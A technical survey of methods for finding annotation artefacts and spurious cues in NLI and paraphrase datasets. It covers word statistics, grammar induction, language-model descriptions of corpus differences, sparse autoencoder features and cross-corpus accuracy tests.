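PMI is 0 when the word and the label are independent. It overrates rare words, because a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score. To correct this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts before computing PMI. If such a word gets 100 extra occurrences under each of the three labels, contradictions account for 101 of its 301 occurrences, barely above a third.

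The odds ratio compares texts that contain the word with texts that don't. Let $a$ be the number of contradictions with the word, $b$ the number of other hypotheses with it, $c$ the number of contradictions without it and $d$ the number of other hypotheses without it. Then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 2 means the word doubles the odds of contradiction. If $b$ is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to all four counts.

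PMI and the odds ratio measure how strong a cue is. The z-statistic that Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use measures how strong the evidence for it is:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences in examples with the label, and $p_0$ is the expected share if the word were unrelated to the label, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is how far $\hat p$ typically deviates from $p_0$ by chance.

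Take an invented corpus of 300,000 hypotheses, 100,000 for each label. One word appears in 1,000 of them, and 450 of those are contradictions. Then

$$z = \frac{0.450 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 1000}} = \frac{0.1167}{0.0149} \approx 7.8.$$

If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 333 of the 1,000 would be contradictions, give or take 15, so 450 is almost certainly not due to chance. But someone who answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared would still be wrong 55% of the time. The PMI is $\log 1.35 = 0.30$ (natural log), and the odds ratio is 1.64.

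An even weaker cue can have a large z, because z grows with the square root of $n$. A word that occurs four times as often with the same share of contradictions has twice the z. The table adds two more invented words from the same corpus. Its last column shows how many more correct answers one would get by answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears than by guessing.

| Word | Hypotheses with it | Contradictions among them | PMI | Odds ratio | z | Extra correct answers |
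| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 100,000 | 35,000 (35%) | 0.05 | 1.12 | 11.2 | 1,667 |
| Less common | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 0.30 | 1.64 | 7.8 | 117 |
| Rare | 50 | 45 (90%) | 0.99 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 28 |

The common word has the largest z, but it barely helps predict the label of any one hypothesis. It still yields the most extra correct answers because it appears in a third of the corpus. Sorting by PMI or the odds ratio is better for finding a rule that a model might follow blindly, while z is better for measuring how far a dataset departs from balance. In either case, reporting $\hat p$ and $n$ is useful too.

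Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words from SNLI, using a z threshold of about 5 to correct for the number of tests. A word that occurs 100,000 times exceeds this threshold if 34.1% of its occurrences have the same label, compared with the one third expected if the three labels were balanced. They found many more departures from balance than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The two words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", which is consistent with annotators' habit of adding a purpose to the premise when they write neutral hypotheses.

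These weak cues may still affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after it had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

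They also argue that larger datasets are more likely to have artefacts. In their model of data collection there are two equally common labels, and a biased writer discards a proportion $r$ of the examples that combine a certain word with the "wrong" label. Among the examples that remain, the share of the word's occurrences under the other label is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.1, the share is 52.6% however much data the writer produces, but z rises from 1.7 with 1,000 occurrences to 5.3 with 10,000. Gardner and colleagues count a departure as an artefact only when it is statistically detectable, so by their definition the larger dataset has an artefact and the smaller one doesn't, even though the writer's bias is the same in both.

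The formula for z assumes that occurrences are independent, so repeated sentences inflate z. It also depends on which text is counted. Gardner and colleagues describe counting words in whole examples, which include the premise, and each SNLI premise appears with all three labels. If the word with 1,000 occurrences in hypotheses also occurred 3,000 times in premises, evenly across the labels, its z would fall from 7.8 to 3.9, below their threshold.

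### When hiding the premise finds nothing

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. Feng and colleagues show this with two altered versions of SNLI. In the first, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance, because it sees each hypothesis equally often with every label, but a classifier that sees the premise can read the label there.

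A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so in the second version they split the answer between the two sentences. Each premise gets one code word and each hypothesis another:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

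Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word says anything on its own, but together they determine the label.

SICK comes close to being a natural example of a dataset where simple comparisons of the two sentences predict the label but the hypothesis alone does not. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 56.87% on it, exactly the majority baseline. Zhang and colleagues' classifier scored 70.1% using 15 features that compare the two sentences, such as the number of shared words and the difference in length. A neural network that read both sentences scored only slightly higher, at 71.3%. The hypothesis-only result depends on the classifier, however, because RoBERTa-large scored four points above the baseline using only SICK's hypotheses.

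Feng and colleagues also found such cues in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For example, given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the classifier now correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because people in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That's true of "camera", but if the noun were "dog" and the hypothesis mentioned a cat, the noun would be real evidence. Some of the gain may therefore be legitimate.

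### Patterns that link the two texts

Some cues lie in the relation between two sentences, so counting single words can't find them, and nobody can list all such relations in advance. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) searches for these cues with a program that learns a grammar from the data.

A grammar of this kind is a set of rules, each with a probability, for building a sentence out of smaller pieces. Theirs builds two sentences at once. Each end point of the tree pairs a word in one sentence with a word in the other, or with nothing. For "A man is walking" and "A person is walking", the end points are a/a, man/person, is/is and walking/walking. If the second sentence began "A tall person", another end point would pair "tall" with nothing.

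The program learns the grammar without seeing any labels, then finds the most probable tree for each pair of sentences. Each part of a tree, together with all the words under it, becomes a feature $Z$ that a pair either has or lacks. The program ranks these features by their mutual information with the label $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{y} p(y,z) \log \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}.$$

This is PMI averaged over all combinations of label and feature presence or absence, so rare features score low without special treatment. Finally, the program groups similar features that favour the same label.

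The method is slow for long texts, so Friedman and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths multiply to less than 225. About 80% of SNLI pairs and 70% of QQP pairs meet this limit. In MNLI, where the average premise is 22 words, a premise of that length could be paired only with a hypothesis of at most ten words.

They then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa do worse when an example doesn't have the label that a pattern in it usually goes with. For each pattern, they divided the validation examples that contain it into supporting examples, which have the usual label, and counterexamples, which don't. The last two columns give accuracy on supporting examples and then on counterexamples.

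| Pattern | Usual label | Training pairs | Share with that label | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI: opposite verb (standing/sitting) | contradiction | 695 | 92.6% | 99.4%, 55.6% | 98.8%, 66.7% |
| SNLI: opposite subject (man/woman) | contradiction | 1,235 | 91.1% | 96.9%, 61.5% | 97.3%, 76.9% |
| SNLI: added adjective (nothing/tall) | neutral | 1,945 | 72.1% | 94.4%, 69.2% | 94.2%, 74.1% |
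| SNLI: definite article (a/the) | contradiction | 15,436 | 39.2% | 86.2%, 82.2% | 88.9%, 82.9% |
| QQP: shared topic (world war/world war) | paraphrase | 2,179 | 82.9% | 98.4%, 56.9% | 96.2%, 66.7% |
| QQP: new question word (why/how) | non-paraphrase | 3,348 | 70.8% | 87.4%, 81.2% | 89.6%, 78.8% |
| QQP: deleted word (like/nothing) | non-paraphrase | 21,299 | 61.6% | 85.4%, 86.8% | 86.9%, 86.9% |

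The word "the" is a weak cue with a large z. Its z is about 15 by Gardner and colleagues' formula, but only 39.2% of the pairs containing it are contradictions, and both models do only slightly worse on its counterexamples.

The gap doesn't appear for deleted words in QQP, although Friedman and colleagues say it appears for every pattern. There, BERT does slightly better on the counterexamples than on the examples that fit the pattern, and RoBERTa does equally well on both. Some of the largest gaps rest on very few examples. The validation set is about a quarter the size of the training set, so it should contain roughly 170 pairs with an opposite verb, including only about a dozen counterexamples.

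Counterexamples may also be harder for other reasons. If the premise mentions a man, the hypothesis mentions a woman and the label isn't contradiction, the sentences may be about two different people, or the annotators may have disagreed. So these results show that the patterns correlate with errors, but not that they cause them. Friedman and colleagues then inserted three patterns into existing SNLI examples, and BERT often switched to the label associated with the inserted pattern.

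### Predicting QQP labels without the questions

The most extreme form of partial input leaves out the text altogether. Zhang and colleagues predicted QQP labels from three counts for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions appear in pairs with both. The third count alone reached 79.66%, as much as all three together. Fifteen features comparing the two questions' text reached only 68.20%, and a neural network given the questions reached 82.58%.

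They don't explain why shared partners predict the label so well. It is probably because rewordings of a popular question form clusters. If A, B and C all ask how to lose weight and the dataset pairs each with the other two, then A and B share C as a partner, while two questions from different clusters seldom share one.

The counts cover the whole dataset, including the test pairs but not the test labels. A program judging a single new pair of questions has no such counts. The leak matters because a model may learn from the wording which questions are frequent, as their network appeared to do when it gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once.

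SNLI and MNLI hardly have this problem. The same three counts predicted the label with 36.6% accuracy on SNLI, against a majority baseline of 33.7%, and fell below the baseline on both halves of MNLI.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the leak inflates scores. They first predicted each pair's label from the counts, then worked backwards to the probability $P(S=y \mid l)$ that a collector who sees counts $l$ would have been looking for a pair with that label. Each pair gets the weight

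$$w = \frac{1}{P(S=y \mid l)}.$$

In the earlier example of such a collector, 80 of every 100 pairs of frequent questions were duplicates. Each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each non-duplicate a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer favour either label.

Weighting the test set this way reduced accuracy from counts alone from 79.63% to 54.40%. The accuracy of a network trained normally on the text dropped from 83.97% to 78.76%, which suggests that about five points of its score came from the leak. That estimate is uncertain because the weights range from 0.51 to 4,953, so a few pairs can have a large effect on the result. It also assumes that the counts capture everything about how Quora selected pairs.

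### Which correlations are spurious?

The searches above find cues as varied as "nobody", man/woman and the number of times a question occurs. In a test of language understanding, Gardner and colleagues count any correlation between the label and a single feature, such as a word, as spurious. They call a task a competency problem if $p(y \mid x_i)$ is the same for every label $y$, whatever the feature $x_i$. They reason that competent readers never settle the meaning of a text from one word. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. They accept that a program for sorting reviews would do well to use the word, but argue that a test of understanding should not reward doing so.

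Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this rule treats very different correlations alike. He imagines reviews with three parts, such as "The pizza / was / delicious". If 75% of pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" predicts a positive label, as "delicious" does. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the review positive, but replacing "delicious" with "greasy" usually doesn't. The correlation for "pizza" would reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza, while the one for "delicious" would fail only if the word changed its meaning.

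He also shows how much balance the rule requires. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and 10% of each use a negation, as in "was not disappointing", then 90% of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive. This happens because people use negation less often than plain statements, not because anyone introduced a bias. Half of all reviews would have to contain a negation for neither the adjective nor the negation to predict the label. Even then, changing either one would flip the label, so a feature can affect the label without predicting it on its own.

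In Eisenstein's view, a feature is spurious only if it correlates with the label and changing it alone would leave the correct label unchanged. Judging the second condition requires knowledge of the task. The counts in QQP are clearly spurious by this standard, because how often a question appears in Quora's dataset doesn't affect whether it means the same thing as another question.

Negation is a harder case because adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label. Eisenstein concedes that neither his criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' can distinguish negation from the words that carry the content. But how the label changes depends on the premise. If two dogs are running through a field, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and adding "not" makes it an entailment. So "not" should not predict contradiction on its own, and Gardner and colleagues' rule works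 better here than it does for reviews, because the label also depends on the premise.

The rule works less well for a pattern like man/woman, which already depends on both sentences. If a caption shows one man and the hypothesis says the person is a woman, the pattern is a valid reason to answer "contradiction". The same pattern is misleading when the caption shows a man and a woman and the hypothesis is about the woman. Gardner and colleagues mostly apply the rule to single words and admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

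## Describing in words how two corpora differ

Word scores and learned grammars return lists that the reader has to interpret. This is easy when the top words are "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", which point to negation, but many lists are less clear. Some differences, such as a change of tone, may not show up in any single word. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to describe the difference in words, for example "contains a negative statement". A language model can write a plausible description of almost any two sets of texts, so the important part of these methods is how they check the description.

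### Propose, then verify

The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues takes two corpora, A and B, and looks for descriptions that fit A better than B.

1. Train a classifier to tell which corpus a text comes from, and rank the texts by its confidence.
2. Put five texts from each corpus into a prompt, and have the language model GPT-3 complete a sentence saying how the texts from A differ. Repeat with other texts until there are 60 descriptions.
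3. Score each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each corpus.
4. Output the five descriptions with the highest scores.

The first step helps because the corpora overlap, so five random texts from each may look alike. A third of the prompts use only the 5% of texts on which the classifier is most confident, a third use the top 20%, and the rest use any text. But the most distinctive texts exaggerate the difference. If the top 5% of SNLI's premises were mostly about climbers, GPT-3 might propose "is about climbing", which is false of nearly all the others. Scoring the proposed descriptions on random pairs catches this mistake.

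Let $h(x_A, x_B)$ be 1 if people would say that the description fits $x_A$ better than $x_B$, and 0 otherwise. The score is the classification accuracy,

$$\text{CA}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_A \sim A,\; x_B \sim B}\,[h(x_A, x_B)],$$

which is the share of random pairs in which the description picks out the text from A. A useless description scores about 0.5. Having people judge 400 pairs for each of 60 descriptions would take 24,000 judgements, so a second language model, UnifiedQA, answers in their place. It gets each pair in both orders. The pair counts as 1 if the answer favours the text from A both times, 0 if it favours the text from B both times, and 0.5 if the answers conflict. This cancels out any tendency to say "yes" regardless of the texts.

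Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described one of the classes, for example as "is against feminism". They rated how close the system's five descriptions came to the human one, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one description had the same or nearly the same meaning. (The 31% comes from adding up their ratings.)

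| Model that proposes | Fine-tuned for the task | Verifier | Tasks matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 Curie (13 billion parameters) | no | no | 7% |
| GPT-3 Curie | no | yes | 31% |
| GPT-3 Curie | yes | yes | 61% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters) | yes | yes | 76% |

Verification alone more than quadrupled the matches. Memorised training descriptions can't account for much of the rest, because a version that could only choose among them matched 19%. The best system needed five attempts to reach 76%, and its top description alone matched 59%. In a few cases the human description was the worse one. For SUBJ, the set of film reviews and plot summaries, "is a plot summary of a film" was rated "unrelated", even though the texts it described were plot summaries.

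### What the first system found in these datasets

When the system compared the hypotheses of MNLI's contradictions with those of its entailments, it returned "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". Gururangan and colleagues had reported this cue four years earlier, so the result shows that the method can recover a strong cue, but not that it can find one nobody suspected. Unlike a word count, these descriptions also don't show how often the cue occurs or how well it predicts the label.

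Zhong and colleagues compared SNLI with MNLI, and the system returned "describes a picture" for SNLI. They also compared QQP with TwitterPPDB, a paraphrase dataset made from tweets. The system described the tweets as more often about news stories and QQP's texts as containing a question. Anyone who knows where these datasets come from could have guessed these differences, so the descriptions are a good check that the method works. But they don't identify cues, because neither comparison involves the labels.

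The system also found that spam messages contain more hyperlinks than other messages, a cue that Zhong and colleagues later tested on a classifier. They note that their verifier was worse at recognising hyperlinks than a simple rule would be. When a description names something a program can count, counting it is better than relying on the verifier.

### Stating a goal

Two corpora usually differ in several ways at once, and most of the differences may be irrelevant. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues therefore added a goal to the prompt, a written description of how the corpora came about and what the user wants to know. They call the task D5, short for goal-driven discovery of distributional differences via language descriptions.

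D5 also judges each text on its own instead of in pairs, so a description has to be true or false of a single text. The system rewrites "is more likely to include slang" as "includes slang". A comparison such as "is longer" cannot be judged from one text, so length has to be measured separately.

D5 also changes the prompts, which now hold up to 25 texts from each corpus, chosen so that no word is much more common on one side. The largest allowed gap is a quarter of the number of texts, or about six. This keeps GPT-3 from proposing obvious descriptions such as "uses the word 'hey'", but it also partly hides cues like "not", so D5 can't replace counting words when looking for shortcuts.

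The measure of a difference is its validity. Let $T(h,x)$ be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description $h$ is true of text $x$. Three crowd workers each choose an answer between "certainly no" (0) and "certainly yes" (1), and $T$ is their average. Then

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)].$$

If every answer is yes or no, $V$ is the share of corpus A that fits the description minus the share of corpus B that does. A value of 0 means the description fits equal shares of both.

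Human ratings are expensive, so D5 first uses a language model, Flan-T5, to compute $V'$, an estimate of validity on the half of the data it searches. The system discards any description whose $V'$ is not significantly above zero, at a significance threshold of 0.001. Researchers can then pay people to measure $V$ on the half set aside.

This example illustrates the last stage with invented numbers. Suppose the system proposes five descriptions of SNLI's premises, and people judge 100 held-out premises from each corpus. The p-value is the probability of a gap in SNLI's favour at least as large as the one observed if the corpora didn't differ. The last column gives the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for a false discovery rate of 10%.

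| Description | SNLI | MNLI | V | p-value | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| describes people outdoors | 60 | 42 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| mentions an animal | 15 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| mentions clothing | 21 | 13 | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.06 |
| involves a sport | 12 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| mentions a colour | 20 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.360 | 0.10 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure keeps the first four descriptions, including "mentions clothing", whose p-value exceeds its own limit. A plain 5% threshold would have kept only the first two. The correction can be less strict than a plain threshold because it allows up to a tenth of the findings it keeps, on average, to be false.

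### How often D5 finds a known difference

To test D5 on problems with known answers, Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, a set of 300 corpus pairs written by language models. The two corpora in each pair differ in two ways. For example, one may be mostly about sport and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal is to find a difference in topic, sport is the right answer and language is a distractor.

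The proposer was either GPT-4 or an older version of GPT-3. The system output the proposal with the highest $V'$ when it used the validator, and a random proposal when it didn't. Another language model judged whether the output meant the same as the right answer.

| | GPT-4, with goal | GPT-4, no goal | GPT-3, with goal | GPT-3, no goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With validator | 27% | 15% | 12% | 2% |
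| Without validator | 8% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Even the best version gave the right answer in only about a quarter of the problems. The other outputs may still have been true, since "is in English" would be true and still count as wrong. Only the goal in the prompt specifies which of the two differences to report. The validator never receives the goal, so it can't reject the other difference, the distractor, which separates the corpora perfectly.

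The score also depends on how strict the judge is. When related answers counted as correct, the best version reached 53%. In a variant of the test made from *New York Times* articles, the best score was 61%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested on real data whether including a goal in the prompt makes the descriptions more relevant. Three of the researchers rated descriptions for 100 problems without knowing which prompts had included a goal. They judged 79% of the descriptions fully relevant with a goal and 52% without one. Their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, were 1.68 with a goal and 1.20 without. Crowd workers' averages were 1.56 and 1.44, so the benefit looks much smaller to people outside the project.

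### SNLI's premises and MNLI's premises

The real problems come from OpenD5, a collection of 675 corpus pairs with goals, 131 of them about machine learning. D5 produced 3,296 descriptions for it. People tested only the 21 mentioned earlier, at a cost of about $1,500, and 13 passed. The researchers had picked descriptions that needed no expert knowledge to judge and seemed likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts, so 13 in 21 is not the success rate of the system as a whole.

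One of the 13 findings is that SNLI's premises involve physical activity more often than MNLI's. Its validity was about 0.13 when judged by people and 0.37 when judged by Flan-T5.

A validity of 0.13 means that, in 100 premises from each corpus, about 13 more of SNLI's fit the description. It doesn't say how common such premises are. The shares could be 15% and 2%, or 60% and 47%. Suppose someone has one premise from each corpus and has to say which is SNLI's. Going by the description, and tossing a coin when it fits both or neither, they would be right with probability

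$$\frac{1+V}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.13}{2} \approx 0.57,$$

which is not much better than guessing. Zhong and colleagues report a somewhat higher figure of 0.64 for the probability that a random SNLI premise gets a higher rating than a random MNLI premise, with ties counting half. The gap between 0.57 and 0.64 presumably arises because the workers' answers were graded. A premise with "likely no" outranks one with "certainly no", although the two differ by only 0.25.

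A difference this small can't explain a large drop in accuracy by itself. Suppose a model is 20 percentage points more accurate on premises about physical activity than on other premises. If the share of premises about physical activity is 13 percentage points lower in a new corpus, the model's accuracy falls by $0.13 \times 20 = 2.6$ points. If a model loses much more than that between SNLI and MNLI, most of the loss must have another cause.

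The estimate is also imprecise. The p-value of 0.0049 implies a standard error of about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.23. Flan-T5's figure of 0.37 is well outside that range. The p-value for Flan-T5's figure is around $10^{-100}$, which rules out chance in the selection of texts but not mistakes in the ratings.

$V'$ was higher than $V$ for all 13 descriptions, averaging 0.29 compared with 0.12. One likely reason is that the researchers favoured descriptions that looked likely to reach significance, which would include some that Flan-T5 scored too highly. Careless answers from crowd workers would also pull $V$ towards zero. The two measures ranked the descriptions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.71, so $V'$ is useful for choosing which descriptions to test but not for estimating the size of a difference.

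### No validated description for QQP

OpenD5 includes the pair made from QQP's paraphrase and non-paraphrase questions, but none of the 13 validated findings concerns it. D5 may well have produced descriptions for QQP, but without human ratings they are only suggestions. One of the 13 findings does come from comparing the errors of an SNLI-trained model with those of an MNLI-trained model.

Testing them would probably take more ratings than the SNLI comparison did. The number of texts needed from each corpus is roughly

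$$n \approx \frac{6.2 \times 2p(1-p)}{V^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $V$ at the 5% level, where $p$ is the share of texts that fit the description. If $p$ is 0.3, a difference of 0.13 needs about 150 texts from each side and a difference of 0.05 needs about 1,000. Differences between the QQP pools may well be small, because many of the same questions occur in both.

Like any comparison of single questions, D5 can't find word overlap in this pair. A researcher could instead treat both questions as one text, so that a description such as "both questions name the same place" can be true or false of it. The method allows this, but a program can measure word overlap more reliably.

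### Compared with word counts

Zhong and colleagues compared D5's output on SynD5 with the five most distinctive words according to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence. Sometimes one word was enough to identify the difference, such as "yo" for rap lyrics. In another case, the reader had to infer from "rank", "higher" and "university" that the difference involved changes in college rankings. Single words are poorly suited to revealing a difference such as the style of biblical scripture, which lies mainly in sentence structure.

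Unlike descriptions, counts take little compute, can be reproduced exactly, and show how many texts contain a cue and how well it predicts the label. A description can also cover some cues and miss others. For example, "contains a negative statement" covers "nobody", "no" and "never" in SNLI's contradictions, but not "sleeping" or "cat", which contradict a caption without negation.

It therefore makes sense to count words first, then use descriptions to look for the remaining differences. One can remove the texts that contain the cues already found and run D5 on the rest to see whether the corpora still differ in some other way. The same removal rule should apply to both corpora, or the removal will itself create a difference.

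### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A third approach uses a language model's internal representations. When a model processes a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number in this list is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent many concepts, and each concept is spread over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every number is zero. If $x$ is the activation, the SAE computes

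$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the $W$s and $b$s are numbers learned in training. Training pushes $\hat x$ to be close to $x$ while keeping most of $a$ at zero. Because only a few entries of $a$ can be active at a time, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. These entries are called features.

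Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the features to compare datasets. They run every text through Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features, and record which features activate anywhere in the text. For each feature, they subtract the share of texts in one dataset that activate it from the share in the other. This is the same calculation as $V$, with a feature in place of a human judgement. A language model labels each feature after comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. They then prompt a language model to combine the labels of the features with the largest differences into a short list of descriptions.

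This reverses the order of D5. The SAE supplies tens of thousands of candidate differences before anyone looks at the two corpora, so a few unrepresentative texts in a prompt can't skew them. But it can only find differences that match its features, and those depend on its training data, which here was chatbot conversations. A feature's label can also be wrong even when the difference is real. For example, the leading feature for film musicals had a label about developing a creative scenario.

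Jiang and colleagues tested the method on film descriptions from different genres and on chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. They used GPT-5 to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the top five features matched the known difference. They rated a baseline the same way, in which GPT-5 described the main difference in a sentence. They then measured how many tokens the method and other baselines used on three comparisons of chatbot answers. In these other baselines, a language model lists differences and then summarises or groups them.

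| | SAE features | Language model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on film genres | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Score on tones | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Tokens, one model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3–27.5 million |
| Tokens, a fine-tuned model against its base model | 0.7 million | 1.3–1.7 million |
| Tokens, one model with and without an added prompt | 7.4 million | 13.3–15.4 million |

The language model did clearly better than the SAE on genres and about equally well on tones. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the SAE is two to eight times cheaper, but the saving is larger when comparing many datasets, because the features for each text can be reused. For just two corpora, the SAE saves about half the tokens, not counting SAE training.

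On the chatbot answers, the SAE's descriptions had larger differences on average than the language model's. Some of the SAE's descriptions concerned small surface features, such as the word "the" at the start of a problem statement, a kind of cue that matters in SNLI. But in comparisons of just two sets of answers, the SAE's descriptions together covered about as many answers as the language model's, or slightly fewer.

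SAE features can also reveal links between two parts of an example. Jiang and colleagues used a version of pointwise mutual information to look for prompt features that often occur with particular answer features. In data used to train the chatbot Tulu-3, they found that the phrase "I hope it is correct" in answers was associated with certain mathematics prompts. One could search NLI data the same way for links between premises and hypotheses.

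### Newer comparisons and stricter tests

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares the two approaches directly. It applies both to two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then tests the resulting descriptions on 500 other prompts. The approaches were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were more general. For one pair of models, the language model reported more tables in one model's answers, while the SAE method reported more of the characters used to draw tables.

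Only the language-model method detected that one model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Length is also a cue in SNLI and MNLI, so measuring it directly is safer than relying on either method to detect it. Neither method detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in the answers.

Kempf and colleagues also split the size of a difference into two parts. The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts for which the description applies to one answer more than to the other, and the accuracy is how often it then picks the right model. The overall difference is

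$$f \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

One description, about harmful advice, applied to only 3.4% of prompts but was right every time, giving a difference $V$ of 3.4 points. A description that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time would give the same $V$. The first would be reliable for the few texts it covers, while the second would be almost useless for judging any one text. A small $V$ is therefore easier to interpret when reported with how often the description applies and how often it is right.

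Other recent systems focus on the statistical test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits its data in half, keeping all answers to the same prompt together. A language model typically gets 20 pairs of answers from one half and proposes a difference, which must then pass a blinded test on the other half.

D5 tests each description separately, so it can count one finding twice. For airline reviews, it produced two descriptions about rude staff, which differed only in whether the staff were also unprofessional or unhelpful. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) instead puts all the descriptions into one regression on held-out data and accepts those that help predict the outcome when the others are included. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance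 threshold by the number of tests. This is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg, so it will miss more real differences. Two near-duplicate descriptions may also both fail, because neither adds much to the prediction when the other is included.

Researchers who generate new test data have to keep earlier results from influencing it. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), the language model that writes new test questions receives the description and a list of earlier questions, but not their answers. SNLI, MNLI and QQP are fixed collections, so the equivalent precaution is to leave the held-out half unread until the descriptions are final.

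The same two-stage design now works for images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) proposes differences from small samples and ranks them on the full datasets, because comparing large datasets directly is still not feasible. It uses only models that anyone can download, which makes it much easier to repeat a comparison exactly. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues could not share their fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 and had to train a substitute for other researchers.

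## Training on one corpus and testing on the other

Words and descriptions can show how two corpora differ, but not how much the difference affects a model's accuracy. To measure that effect, a researcher trains a model on one corpus and tests it on the other. The resulting drop in accuracy is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because its size depends on the choice of baseline score and several causes can produce the same drop.

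### Six models and three corpora

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, on MNLI and on the two combined. Two of the models, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, encode each sentence separately and then compare the encodings. ESIM also compares the sentences word by word, and KIM adds information from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The last two, BERT and ESIM with ELMo, build on language models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text.

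The third corpus, SICK, has 9,840 sentence pairs. Its makers produced them automatically from descriptions of photographs and videos, so no worker wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. It is too small to train these models, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used it only for testing. They didn't test the models trained on both corpora on MNLI, which leaves eight combinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the drop from the score on the model's own test set. (For models trained on both corpora, that is the score on SNLI. All MNLI scores are for the matched development set.)

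| Training → test | BiLSTM-max | HBMP | ESIM | KIM | ESIM + ELMo | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI → SNLI | 86.1 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 55.7 (30.4) | 56.3 (30.3) | 59.2 (28.8) | 61.7 (26.9) | 64.2 (24.4) | 75.5 (14.9) |
| SNLI → SICK | 54.5 (31.6) | 53.1 (33.5) | 54.3 (33.7) | 55.8 (32.8) | 56.7 (31.9) | 56.9 (33.5) |
| MNLI → MNLI | 73.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
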